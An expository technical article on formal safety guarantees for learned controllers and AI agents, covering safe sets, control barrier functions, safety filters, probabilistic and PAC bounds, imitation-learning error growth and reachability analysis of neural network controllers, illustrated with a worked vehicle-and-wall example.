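# Safety guarantees for learned AI agents under model, perception and controller error

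## The control loop, the safe set and the three sources of error

In control engineering, a safety guarantee is a proven claim that, under certain assumptions, a system will avoid a specified kind of harm, or that the probability of that harm is below a stated figure. Engineers want such proofs for aircraft, cars, power networks and medical devices, where a malfunction can kill people. Formal verification checks whether an existing system meets a written requirement, and controller synthesis builds a controller that meets it by construction. Researchers developed both on the assumption that they would have an accurate mathematical model of the system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) notes that in practice such models are often missing, oversimplified or too complex to use.

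Safety is harder to guarantee for a learned agent, which is a machine or program whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. Examples are a robot arm that learned by trial and error to pick up objects and a language model that edits files by issuing commands. Nobody wrote down the rule by which such an agent acts. Its perception may come from a second trained network, and the model that predicts the effects of its actions may come from a third. *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems* (Cheng, 2021) cites two well-known robots of the period, a robotic hand that solved a Rubik's cube in 20% of its attempts and a sorting arm that grasped objects successfully 96% of the time. These results were impressive but far from what work around people requires. Cheng considers a robot that fails 1% of the time frustrating, and one that causes harm 0.01% of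 the time unacceptable.

### The loop, for a robot and for a file-editing agent

At any moment, the state of an agent and its surroundings is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. For a warehouse robot, these include its position, its speed and the locations of shelves and people. The robot cannot access the state directly and relies on an observation, such as a camera image or a distance reading. The controller is whatever turns this observation into an action, such as a wheel speed. The action leads to a new state, and the cycle repeats, perhaps ten times a second. In symbols, next x = f(x, a), where x is the state, a is the action and f is the rule by which the world changes.

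The same loop describes an agent that edits files. Suppose a user asks a language model to tidy up a project folder. The model issues a tool call (a structured command that the surrounding software executes), reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model as the controller and the software around it as the "plant", the engineers' word for the thing under control. The observation is text, and the state is the contents of the disk, the agent's permissions and anything else that affects the outcome of the next command.

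The file agent differs from the robot in two ways. First, its history is a transcript of unlimited length, which no one can analyse state by state. Baheri and Wei therefore replace the transcript with a predicate abstraction, a few true-or-false facts such as whether the agent can write files or whether it is inside a protected directory. This abstraction is sound only if those facts and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of the rest of the transcript. Second, some of the agent's actions are irreversible. A robot that drifts off course can usually steer back, but a deleted database cannot be recovered without a backup.

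### Safe sets, invariance and reachability

The safe set contains only states from which the system is guaranteed to avoid harm. It excludes states that are harmful in themselves, such as a car in contact with a wall, and states from which harm can no longer be avoided. A car one metre from the wall and heading towards it at 50 km/h is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. Engineers usually describe the set with a function h of the state, chosen so that h(x) ≥ 0 inside the set and h(x) < 0 outside. If h also satisfies a condition on how fast it may fall, it is a barrier function.

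A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if that set is forward invariant. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes forward invariance, which is a property of the whole loop under a particular controller, from controlled invariance, which requires only that some controller could keep the state inside the set. The gap between the two is wide for learned agents. A proof that the brakes could always stop the car in time establishes controlled invariance, but it is of little use if the trained network driving the car does not brake. A safety guarantee therefore requires either analysing the network itself or adding a safety filter that corrects its actions before they reach the brakes.

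Invariance must also hold under disturbances, such as gusts and slippery floors. *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020) describes forward invariance that is uniform in the disturbances as key to certifying safety in real applications. "Uniform" means that the property holds for every disturbance in the allowed range.

Engineers can also prove safety using the reachable set, which contains all the states the system could be in at a given time, given its starting states and the allowed errors. If the reachable set at every step up to some horizon contains no harmful state, the system is safe up to that horizon. Computing the set exactly is rarely possible, so engineers compute an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. An over-approximation with no harmful states still proves safety,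 but one that includes harmful states is inconclusive because the system may never be able to reach them. Similarly, Samari and colleagues stress that failing to find a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system doesn't show whether the system is safe or unsafe.

### Where error enters

Model error is the difference between how the state changes and how the model predicts it will change. For example, the robot's wheels slip on a wet patch, or the file agent's delete command follows a link and removes files in a folder nobody expected it to touch.

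Perception error is the difference between the true state and the state the agent infers from sensors or text. For example, an agent may infer from a camera image that a shelf is ten centimetres farther away than it is. For the file agent, a directory listing may be out of date, or a log file may list a backup as successful when it was not.

Controller error is the difference between the action assumed in the safety argument and the action applied. It can arise in the policy, when a trained network chooses an action its designers did not foresee, or in execution, when a motor runs faster than commanded. For the file agent, an execution error occurs when the shell expands a wildcard into a longer list of files than the one someone checked.

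A small example contains all three. A vehicle is x metres from a wall and must keep x at 1 or more. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and the distance changes by the rule

next x = x − 0.1(u + c) − w

where u is the commanded approach speed in metres per second, c is the controller error, also in metres per second, and w is the model error in metres. The sensor reports x + e, where e is the perception error in metres, and the controller has to choose u from this reading because it never has x itself. All three signs run the same way: a positive c means the vehicle approaches faster than commanded, a positive w means it ends the step nearer the wall than the model predicts, and a positive e means the wall is closer than it appears. The command sets the speed directly, so there is no momentum to keep track of and x alone serves as the state. The natural choice for h is h(x) = x − 1.

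### Four claims that all go by the name of safety

"The vehicle is safe" can mean at least four things, and they entitle a reader to quite different conclusions.

A worst-case claim over bounded error is that, for every starting distance in the safe set and every c, w and e within stated limits, x stays at 1 or more at every step. The claim is not probabilistic. A reader may conclude that no collisions happen within those limits, even if an adversary picks the errors. That conclusion no longer holds once any error exceeds its limit, so most of the doubt about a worst-case claim should be about the limits and how they were established.

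A claim of probability within a run treats the errors as random and bounds the chance of harm before some step T. This form suits the file agent, which must not make even one irreversible call before the task ends. If the bound is 1%, an operator who launches 10,000 runs should be prepared for about a hundred harmful ones. The bound is meaningful only with its time span. Cheng works out the rates for a car that plans two seconds ahead. A violation probability of 0.001 per two-second horizon gives roughly one violation an hour (strictly, one every 33 minutes), and a probability of one in a million gives about one every three weeks. By the same arithmetic, human drivers have a violation probability of one in a hundred million or lower. The methods Cheng surveyed almost always used probabilities of 0.001 or above.

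These probabilities also depend on the assumed distribution of the errors. When Cheng fitted Gaussian (bell-curve) models to recorded car trajectories on German highways, the models might pass as valid for violation probabilities of 0.01 and above, but they were highly inaccurate below that. A one-in-a-million bound from such a model therefore reflects the Gaussian assumption rather than how cars actually behave. The test also favoured the models, since it gave them each car's target lane and didn't require them to generalise to unfamiliar situations.

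A guarantee can also hold with some probability over the training or calibration data, which accounts for the chance that the data are unrepresentative. Suppose an engineer sets the limit on w from 500 recorded drives, which might happen to include no slippery days. The guarantee is then that the procedure yields a valid limit for at least, say, 95% of the data sets it might have received. This does not mean that 95% of runs are safe, because all later runs depend on the same data set. If that data set is unrepresentative, the limit may be wrong for every run, however many there are. The literature calls such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

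Many recent results combine the two probabilities. The certificate of Baheri and Wei has the form

Prob over logs [ Prob within a run (harm within T steps) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the inner bound holds for every controller whose executed actions the filter permits. Here ε is the risk that remains in each run, and δ is the risk that the logs misled the whole calculation. There is a worst-case layer in it too, over controllers. Quoting only one of the two numbers leaves out half the claim.

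*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold with confidence 1 − δ at any one fixed state from guarantees that hold with that confidence at all states at once. The distinction matters because an agent passes through many states, and 95% confidence at each state separately does not give 95% confidence for all of them together. A bound that covers all states at once is more conservative, as *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) acknowledges of its own bound, because a single figure for all states has to be the figure for the worst of them.

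The last kind of evidence is test results without proof. Cheng ran 1,000 simulated trials in which a robot crossed a space shared with 3 to 12 other moving agents. The robot collided in 1.5% of trials with a filter that allowed for uncertainty in the other agents' motion, and in 15% with a filter that ignored it. This is good evidence that the first filter is better in that simulator, but on its own it does not establish a bound on the probability of collision.

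Test results can support a rigorous probability claim if the trials are independent and the designers did not tune the system on them. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes the classical method, which applies a binomial tail bound to held-out data. Fifteen collisions in 1,000 such trials would give 95% confidence that the true collision rate is below about 2.3%, and zero collisions would give the same confidence that it is below about 0.3%. Both figures hold only for conditions drawn from the same distribution as the trials. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) observes that even the more sophisticated guarantees of this family typically assume that training and deployment conditions match. Moving from simulator to street is more likely to break this assumption than any of the others.

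### What an average error leaves open

Developers usually report a learned component's accuracy as an average, which does not limit how large its worst error can be. A distance sensor on the vehicle with an average error of one centimetre could be off by a centimetre every time, or it could be perfect in 99 readings out of 100 and off by a full metre in the other. At ten readings a second, the latter would mean a metre-sized error about every ten seconds. The average alone only limits the probability of a large error. By Markov's inequality, an error of a metre or more occurs in at most 1% of readings.

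A sensor's average error applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. If most test readings came from 20 metres away, a sensor that performs badly within two metres of an obstacle will still have a low average error. A vehicle that has to drive towards a wall will rely on the sensor at the distances where it performs badly.

A learned controller's errors can compound because its actions determine which states it encounters next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard analysis for imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. If the network errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, the analysis guarantees only that its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One mistake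 can take the agent into a state that no demonstration covered, where it may keep erring until the end of the run. With ε at 1% and T at 100, an agent whose mistakes were independent would make one on average (Tε), and an agent that never recovered from its first mistake would make about 37. The bound is 100, the most that 100 steps can cost, so it guarantees nothing in this case.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert labels the states the learner reached, and training repeats on the enlarged data set. The extra cost then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error on the learner's own states and u is the most that a single deviation can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the growth is linear. When it cannot, u may be as large as T, and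 the growth is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can improve on the quadratic rate, even with a deterministic expert. Recoverability therefore depends on the environment as much as on the learner, and mistakes are harder to recover from for an agent with permission to delete files than for a car on an empty road.

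Later work finds that imitation errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous than when they are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that for actions such as steering angles and speeds, the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in stable systems, where the effect of a single nudge dies away, though the result for stable systems applies to smooth, simple policies. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in the paper's simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. For discrete choices, such as the words and commands a language model produces, the paper reports that the growth is at most polynomial and that a suitable training objective can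 in some settings remove it. This is encouraging for how faithfully such an agent copies its teacher over a long task, but it doesn't limit the damage a single wrong command can do.

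## Barrier functions and the filters that enforce them

A safety filter must determine many times a second which actions keep the system inside the safe set, and recomputing the reachable set for every proposed action is usually too slow. A barrier function replaces that computation with a single inequality involving the current state and the proposed action. If every action taken satisfies the inequality, the system never leaves the safe set.

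### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

The underlying result is Mitio Nagumo's condition, from the 1940s, for a set to be forward invariant. Suppose a smooth function h describes the set. A system that moves continuously can leave only through the boundary, where h(x) = 0, so it stays inside if and only if h never falls there, that is, dh/dt ≥ 0.

*Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) uses similar reasoning to prove the safety of hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a heating system with a thermostat. A barrier certificate is a function B that is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state. If B also never increases along any path the system can follow, no path from a starting state can reach an unsafe one. This condition must hold for every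 disturbance in the allowed range, so the proof covers the worst case without requiring anyone to compute a reachable set. In one example, a fourth-degree polynomial B proved that a system with an uncertain parameter was safe, which could not have been verified exactly by computing reachable sets over a finite time.

Prajna and Jadbabaie also offered a weaker condition, which requires only that B not increase at states where B = 0. As printed, this condition does not always prevent B from becoming positive. For example, a point moving right at speed 1 with B = x³ satisfies it, because the slope of B is zero at x = 0, yet the point passes into the region where B is positive. Requiring B to decrease strictly at the boundary fixes the problem, as does requiring the gradient of B to be non-zero there. *Control Barrier Functions* states the gradient requirement explicitly and notes that an earlier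 statement of its main theorem omitted it.

A certificate of this kind verifies a finished system. Designing a controller requires a condition on actions, and the first version of a control barrier function demanded that some action keep h from falling anywhere in the safe set. This is far too strict. With h = x − 1, the vehicle from the example could never move towards the wall, even from 100 metres away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, allowed h to fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

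dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. If the vehicle's distance changes at the rate dx/dt = −u, the condition becomes u ≤ γ(x − 1), a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance x − 1.

The theorem applies to systems of the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing the safe set, at least one available action satisfies the condition. The safe set is forward invariant if h is continuously differentiable, its gradient is non-zero on the set's boundary, and the controller is Lipschitz continuous and always chooses an action that satisfies the condition. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in the state changes the action by at most a fixed multiple of that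 change.

When α(h) = γh, the derivative of e^(γt)h is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh). The condition makes this derivative non-negative, so e^(γt)h never decreases. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and h stays non-negative if it starts non-negative.

Ames and colleagues also proved a converse. If a safe set is closed and bounded and some controller keeps the system inside it, then h satisfies the inequality for some α. Requiring the inequality therefore doesn't rule out any such set, although an α that works for one set may be a poor choice for another. A counterexample in the paper shows that the converse can fail for unbounded sets.

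### The nearest safe action

The set of actions that satisfy the condition is usually large, and the filter has to choose one. A natural choice is the action closest to what the learned controller proposed, which leaves the controller alone when it behaves and corrects it as little as possible when it doesn't. If k is the proposed action, the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − k‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

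This is a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The constraint is linear in the action u because dh/dt = q + p·u, where q is the rate at which h would change with no action and p contains the effect of each component of u on dh/dt.

With one constraint and no limits on u, the solution has a closed form. Define the shortfall of the proposed action as

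s = −(p·k + q + α(h))

If s is zero or negative, k already satisfies the condition and the filter passes it unchanged. If s is positive, any acceptable action must satisfy p·(u − k) ≥ s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, p·(u − k) is at most ‖p‖‖u − k‖, so the correction must have length at least s/‖p‖. A correction in the direction of p achieves exactly that length. Both cases fit into one formula:

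u = k + max(0, s) p/‖p‖²

If p is zero, the action has no immediate effect on h. The definition of a control barrier function then ensures that s is zero or negative, so the filter leaves k unchanged. For the vehicle, the formula gives the smaller of the proposed speed and γ(x − 1).

The filter does not depend on how the controller computed k, so it works equally well for a hand-written formula and a neural network with a billion parameters. The proof assumes that F, G and x are exact, but it does not require the network to be accurate. The quality of the controller still affects performance, because the filter will be correcting the controller most of the time if it constantly proposes bad actions. Computation is rarely an obstacle for robots of moderate size. Ames and colleagues report that related quadratic programs have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and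 on scale cars.

Engineers often add a second constraint that requires progress towards a goal. The program can violate this constraint for a penalty, but it must always satisfy the safety constraint. In adaptive cruise control, for instance, the car holds the driver's chosen speed until doing so would bring it too close to the car ahead. A system built this way can remain safe without ever finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this problem. A robot heading for a goal behind a long flat wall, for example, may get stuck at the edge of the safe set because every small movement that the filter allows leads back to the same spot.

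### The condition for a controller that acts in steps

Real controllers are digital. They hold each action for a fraction of a second before choosing the next, and the continuous-time condition can fail in between. Suppose the vehicle is at x = 1.2 and γ is 20 per second. The condition allows a speed of 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres per second. If the vehicle holds that speed for 0.1 seconds, it travels 0.4 metres and ends at x = 0.8, which is 0.2 metres past the limit. The filter checked the condition correctly at the start of the step, but the condition stopped holding once the vehicle moved.

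The discrete-time version constrains the state at the end of the step instead:

h(next) ≥ (1 − g)h(now), with 0 < g ≤ 1

The constant g is the largest fraction of the remaining margin that a single step may use up. Induction shows that h stays non-negative. The system starts in the safe set, so h is non-negative at step 0. If h is non-negative at step t, then (1 − g)h is too, because 1 − g is non-negative, and h at step t + 1 is at least that large. Applying the inequality repeatedly also shows that the margin after t steps is at least (1 − g)^t times its starting value. The argument needs neither derivatives nor a gradient condition. It covers only the end of each step, so a system that could leave the safe set and return within a step needs a separate check.

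In the vehicle example with h = x − 1, g = 0.5, x = 1.2 and no errors, the current margin is 0.2 metres, so the next margin must be at least 0.1. Since the next margin is 0.2 − 0.1u, the filter allows any u up to 1.0 metres per second. It would reduce a proposed speed of 3 to 1.0 and leave a proposed speed of 0.6 unchanged. If the controller always drives as fast as the filter permits, the limits on the first three steps are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 metres per second, and after ten steps the vehicle is about 0.2 millimetres from the boundary. With g = 1, the filter would allow 2.0 metres per second on the first step, which takes the vehicle exactly to the boundary. A smaller g makes the vehicle approach the boundary more slowly and gently.

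The discrete condition is harder to compute with when the dynamics are nonlinear, because h(next) may then depend on u in a complicated way, and the filter can no longer find the nearest safe action by solving a quadratic program. If the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the filter can test each one. The state need not be physical, and researchers have written the condition for sensor readings and for the hidden states of language models.

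### Barriers by hand and by sum-of-squares programming

Everything so far assumes that someone has a valid h. For simple systems, engineers derive one from physical reasoning. In the cruise control example in *Control Barrier Functions*, h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the following car's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. With a minimum time gap of two seconds and a speed of 30 metres per second, the following car must stay at least 60 metres back.

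For harder systems, Prajna and Jadbabaie used sum-of-squares programming. A polynomial is non-negative everywhere if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial is non-negative is computationally intractable in general, but finding a decomposition into squares is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem with efficient solvers. The designer fixes the degree of B and uses a solver to find coefficients that make each barrier condition a sum of squares.

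The conditions have to hold only in certain regions, such as the unsafe set, and a multiplier restricts them to those regions. Suppose the unsafe set consists of the states where r(x) ≥ 0. The solver searches for a sum-of-squares polynomial σ such that B − ε − σr is also a sum of squares, for some small positive ε. In the unsafe set, σr is non-negative, so B must be at least ε and hence positive.

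The weaker barrier condition multiplies B by another unknown polynomial, and a semidefinite program can't handle that product. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore fixed one of the two, solved for the other, and alternated. They tried this on a three-variable system with a controller that switches on and off, to prove that the absolute value of one variable never exceeds 5. The first round proved safety for disturbances up to 0.005, the second up to 0.625, and the third up to the target of 1. The alternation can still settle on a poor answer, because the overall problem is not convex.

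The main limitation is the number of state variables the method can handle. Prajna and Jadbabaie point out that the computation grows only polynomially with this number when the degree is fixed, but even a fourth-degree polynomial has 35 coefficients in three variables, 1,001 in ten and more than 316,000 in fifty. The method also needs dynamics that are polynomial, or that the designer can convert to polynomial form or over-approximate with polynomials, which excludes most systems that contain a large neural network.

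### Trained barriers and barriers proposed by language models

A neural network can represent more complicated barriers than a low-degree polynomial can. To train one, developers sample states, compute how badly the network violates the barrier conditions at each, and adjust its weights to reduce the violations. Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, train a network that computes h from a robot's own state and its laser distance readings. In the notation used here, their penalty for a single step is

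max(0, η + (1 − g)h(now) − h(next))

where η is a safety margin. The penalty is zero when the discrete-time condition holds with at least that margin.

A penalty of zero on every training sample does not prove safety, because the induction needs the condition to hold at every state the system could visit, and training checks only finitely many of them. Suppose a network reproduces h = x − 1 everywhere except in a strip two centimetres wide around x = 0.91, where it outputs 0.2. If no training sample falls in the strip, the penalty is zero. But from x = 1.2, a speed of 2.9 metres per second takes the vehicle to 0.91, where the network's h is still 0.2, so the filter approves the action. Training that rewards the controller for speed would favour such commands. Low average error is especially weak evidence for a barrier because training may steer the controller toward the states where the barrier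 is wrong.

Adding samples improves coverage slowly in high dimensions. In eight dimensions, 2,000 points are equivalent to a grid with fewer than three values along each axis. A proof has to cover the whole region, including the states between the samples. One way to get a proof is to use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. The designer uses it to search for a state that violates the barrier conditions. If the solver proves there is no such state, the barrier is valid for the modelled system. If it finds one, that state becomes a new training example, and the barrier is retrained and checked again. The tool FOSSIL uses this loop to train neural barriers.

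A candidate barrier can come from any source as long as a solver checks it. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose barriers. The benchmark contains 100 systems with one to eight state variables, 68 of which also need a controller. For each system, the language model receives a solved example of a similar problem, if one is on file, and proposes a formula. The software tests the formula on 5,000 sampled states and rejects it if any of them violates a condition. Formulas that pass go to an SMT solver, and those that fail go back to the language model with the conditions they violated. The process allows up to five rounds, each with one initial proposal and up to four revisions.

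One of the solved problems is simple enough to check by hand. Each step sends the point (x₁, x₂) to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁), and the proposed barrier is B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. Every starting point has x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55, so B is at most −0.0375 there. The unsafe region has x₁ of at least 0.45 and x₂ of at least 0.6, so B is at least 0.0625 there. Each step divides the squared distance from the origin by 10,000, so B never increases and no path from the starting region reaches the unsafe one.

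The full process solved 90 of the 100 problems with Claude Sonnet 4, while a single prompt to the same model solved 41. With GPT-4o, the figures were 46 and 17. Both models are now outdated, so the comparison between methods matters more than the totals. Taheri and colleagues credit retrieval, revision and repeated rounds together, but their breakdown suggests that most of the gain came from repeated attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4, the first proposal was correct for 49 problems, only eight more than with the single prompt. The other 41 solutions came from later attempts, up to 24 of which were allowed per problem. A baseline with 25 independent attempts would have shown how much the feedback contributed.

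The ten unsolved problems involved complicated nonlinear dynamics, including mixtures of trigonometric and exponential terms. Either the model never produced a valid barrier, or the solver ran out of time or returned an inconclusive result. Better language models would help with the first kind of failure but would not make the solvers faster. The benchmark also stops at eight variables, so it provides little evidence about systems with hundreds.

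Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, are more sceptical and call the automatic generation of barriers by language models unreliable. A solver addresses much of this objection by rejecting invalid barriers. They also point out that barriers that meet the same safety requirement can make a vehicle behave very differently, and a validity check doesn't distinguish between them. In their system, the language model instead turns the user's instructions into a description of the safe set, along with settings for the estimator that tracks road conditions. The software then estimates the probability Ψ that the vehicle will remain in that set over a fixed future period, and requires each action to satisfy the barrier condition, in expectation, with Ψ − (1 − ε) in place of h. This keeps the expected value of Ψ at 1 − ε or above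 if it starts above that level and the system model and parameter estimates are right. Neither approach can verify that the safe set is the one the user intended.

### When no admissible action remains

The closed-form filter assumes the agent can carry out any correction the formula prescribes, but real brakes and motors have limits. Suppose the vehicle can slow down by at most 5 metres per second each second, or 0.5 metres per second in each step. At x = 3, the rule with g = 0.5 allows a speed of 10 metres per second. One step later the vehicle is at x = 2, where the rule allows only 5, but the brakes can't bring its speed below 9.5. No available action satisfies the condition and a crash is unavoidable, even though the filter approved every earlier action.

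Chauhan and Garg describe this as a kind of short-sightedness, because the condition constrains one step at a time. By their definition, though, a valid barrier must leave at least one available action at every state in its safe set. The function x − 1 is a valid barrier for a vehicle that can set its speed at will, but not for one with limited brakes. The problem therefore arises when designers use a candidate function without checking it against the actuator limits. Combining barriers can cause the same problem, since each may be satisfiable alone while no action satisfies all of them. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) warns that the system may leave the safe set from any state in the combined set where this happens.

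Momentum causes a related problem even when the actuators are unlimited. A braking force changes the speed at once but the distance only later, so for h = x − 1 the term p is zero and the filter cannot enforce the barrier condition by adjusting the force. *Control Barrier Functions* defines ν = dh/dt + r₁h for some positive r₁ and applies the barrier condition to ν, whose rate of change the force does affect. If h and ν both start non-negative, the condition keeps ν non-negative, so dh/dt ≥ −r₁h and h stays non-negative too. In simulation, two barriers of this type guided a walking robot's feet onto stepping stones, where a miss of a few centimetres would mean a fall. The construction does not guarantee that the motors are strong enough, and in 2016 Ames and colleagues called designing barriers for such systems under input limits an open question.

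Backup controllers are one reply. The designer chooses a manoeuvre that the system can always perform, such as full braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began now. For a vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration b, this gives

h = x − v²/(2b) − 1

At 10 metres per second with b = 5, the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, so it must be at least 11 metres from the wall. Under mild smoothness conditions, the resulting h is a valid barrier whose safe set contains no harmful states. The backup manoeuvre is always permitted, so the filter always has an action available in that set. However, a filter whose only backup manoeuvre is braking will reject states from which the vehicle could have swerved to safety. For complicated systems, the filter must also simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how its outcome depends on the current state, which takes a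 lot of computation when there are many variables.

At every step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies the limits and the barrier condition for the next H steps, then applies the first action. This allows more actions than a backup fixed in advance, but the search is generally non-convex and needs an accurate model. A plan that is safe for H steps may still lead to a violation at step H + 1, so the designer usually requires it to end in a state from which safety is guaranteed, such as standing still. If a later search fails, the system can carry out the rest of the previous plan.

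Chauhan and Garg do the search during training. An optimiser computes safe action sequences in a simulator, and a transformer network learns to imitate its corrections, so the deployed robot can act without solving an optimisation problem. They report better safety rates and faster responses than competing methods. However, no filter checks the network's actions in deployment, so the method loses the filter's guarantee and the evidence for its safety is experimental.

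### Disturbances and input-to-state safety

If a filter ignores disturbances such as wind, the true state may leave the safe set even when the filter calculates every step correctly. Input-to-state safety limits how far outside the set the state can go. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a slightly larger set remains forward invariant under disturbances, and *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies input-to-state safety to road vehicles.

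In discrete time, if the disturbance can lower h by at most d in each step, the filter guarantees only that h(next) ≥ (1 − g)h(now) − d. If h(now) ≥ −d/g, then h(next) ≥ −(1 − g)d/g − d = −d/g, so the enlarged set where h ≥ −d/g is forward invariant. In continuous time, the same argument with α(h) = γh gives h ≥ −d/γ, where d is now the greatest rate at which the disturbance can lower h.

If gusts push the vehicle at most 1 centimetre closer to the wall in each step, then d = 0.01, and with g = 0.5 the margin never falls below −0.02, so the vehicle stays at least 0.98 metres from the wall. A designer who needs the full metre can set h = x − 1.02 instead. The overshoot could reach 10 centimetres at g = 0.1 but only 1 centimetre at g = 1, though a larger g also lets the vehicle approach faster. If the actuators can meet the stricter condition, the filter can instead add d to the right-hand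 side, which keeps the original set invariant. Measurement-robust barriers make a similar allowance for perception error.

The enlarged set is invariant only if the system can move back towards the original set after leaving it. At x = 0.98, the condition requires h to rise from −0.02 to at least −0.01 before the next gust, so the vehicle must reverse at 0.1 metres per second or more. A vehicle with no reverse gear can only stop, and each further gust would carry it another centimetre towards the wall. Relying on this result also means assuming that a small excursion does little harm. This is often true of distances, but a rule against deleting a database cannot be broken by a small margin.

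## Computing every state a neural network controller could reach

A safety filter can keep a system safe without anyone analyzing its neural network controller, but only if the designer has a valid barrier and, at every step, the system has an available action that satisfies it. The alternative is to verify the closed loop, including the network, by over-approximating the set of states the system can reach and checking that set for harmful states.

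### One step at a time

The vehicle from the earlier sections shows how this works. Its distance from the wall changes by the rule next x = x − 0.1(u + c) − w and must stay at 1 metre or more. Suppose its controller is a network with a single neuron:

u = 5 ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

ReLU stands for rectified linear unit, a very common kind of artificial neuron. This controller always drives at the fastest speed that the discrete-time filter with g = 0.5 would permit. Suppose also that the vehicle starts between 2 and 2.2 metres from the wall, that c is at most 0.1 metres per second in either direction, that w is at most 0.01 metres in either direction, and that the sensor is perfect. The verification repeats four steps:

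1. Enclose the starting states, here in the interval [2, 2.2].
2. Bound the network's output over that interval. The speed u lies in [5, 6].
3. Push the interval through the dynamics with every allowed error. The smallest possible next distance is 2 − 0.1(6 + 0.1) − 0.01 = 1.38, and the largest is 2.2 − 0.1(5 − 0.1) + 0.01 = 1.72.
4. Check that the result contains no unsafe state, and start again with [1.38, 1.72] as the new interval.

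The second round gives [1.00, 1.55], which just passes. These intervals contain every distance the vehicle could reach, so the vehicle is provably safe for two steps as long as the errors stay within their limits.

The third round gives [0.705, 1.57], which overlaps the unsafe region. This is a false alarm, because the true range after three steps is 1.09 to 1.185 metres. The 0.705 comes from combining the vehicle's closest possible distance to the wall with the speed the network would choose at the farthest possible distance, and a vehicle can't be at both distances at once.

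A failed check therefore doesn't settle whether the system is safe, so verification tools usually run simulations as well. A single simulated run that enters the unsafe region, with errors within their limits, proves that the system is unsafe. If the tool finds neither a proof of safety nor such a run, it reports "unknown". In this example the vehicle is safe for four steps, but on the fifth the worst errors can bring it to 0.9925 metres. A proof of safety for four steps would have been correct, but it would not have covered the fifth.

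If the system moves continuously, the tool must also enclose the states between steps. If the sensor has an error e, the tool must widen the interval it gives the network by the largest allowed value of e.

### Bounding the output of a network

For one neuron the second step is trivial, but for thousands it is most of the work. Consider a network with two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

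This is the absolute value of x, so the true range of y is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic computes each neuron's range separately, gets [0, 1] for both, and adds them to get [0, 2]. The upper limit is twice the true one because the calculation ignores that the neurons share the input x and so cannot both equal 1 at once.

Linear bound propagation keeps that fact. Instead of enclosing each neuron between two numbers, it encloses it between two straight lines. On [−1, 1] the graph of ReLU(x) lies on or below the line through its endpoints, (x + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two bounds, x cancels:

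y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

Since neither neuron can be negative, y ≥ 0, and the tool has recovered the exact range.

In a network with many layers, the method works backwards from the output. It first writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To find an upper bound on the output, it replaces each neuron with a linear function of that neuron's input, using the neuron's upper bounding line if its weight is positive and its lower bounding line if its weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function of the network's inputs. The maximum of that function over a box of inputs is at one of the corners.

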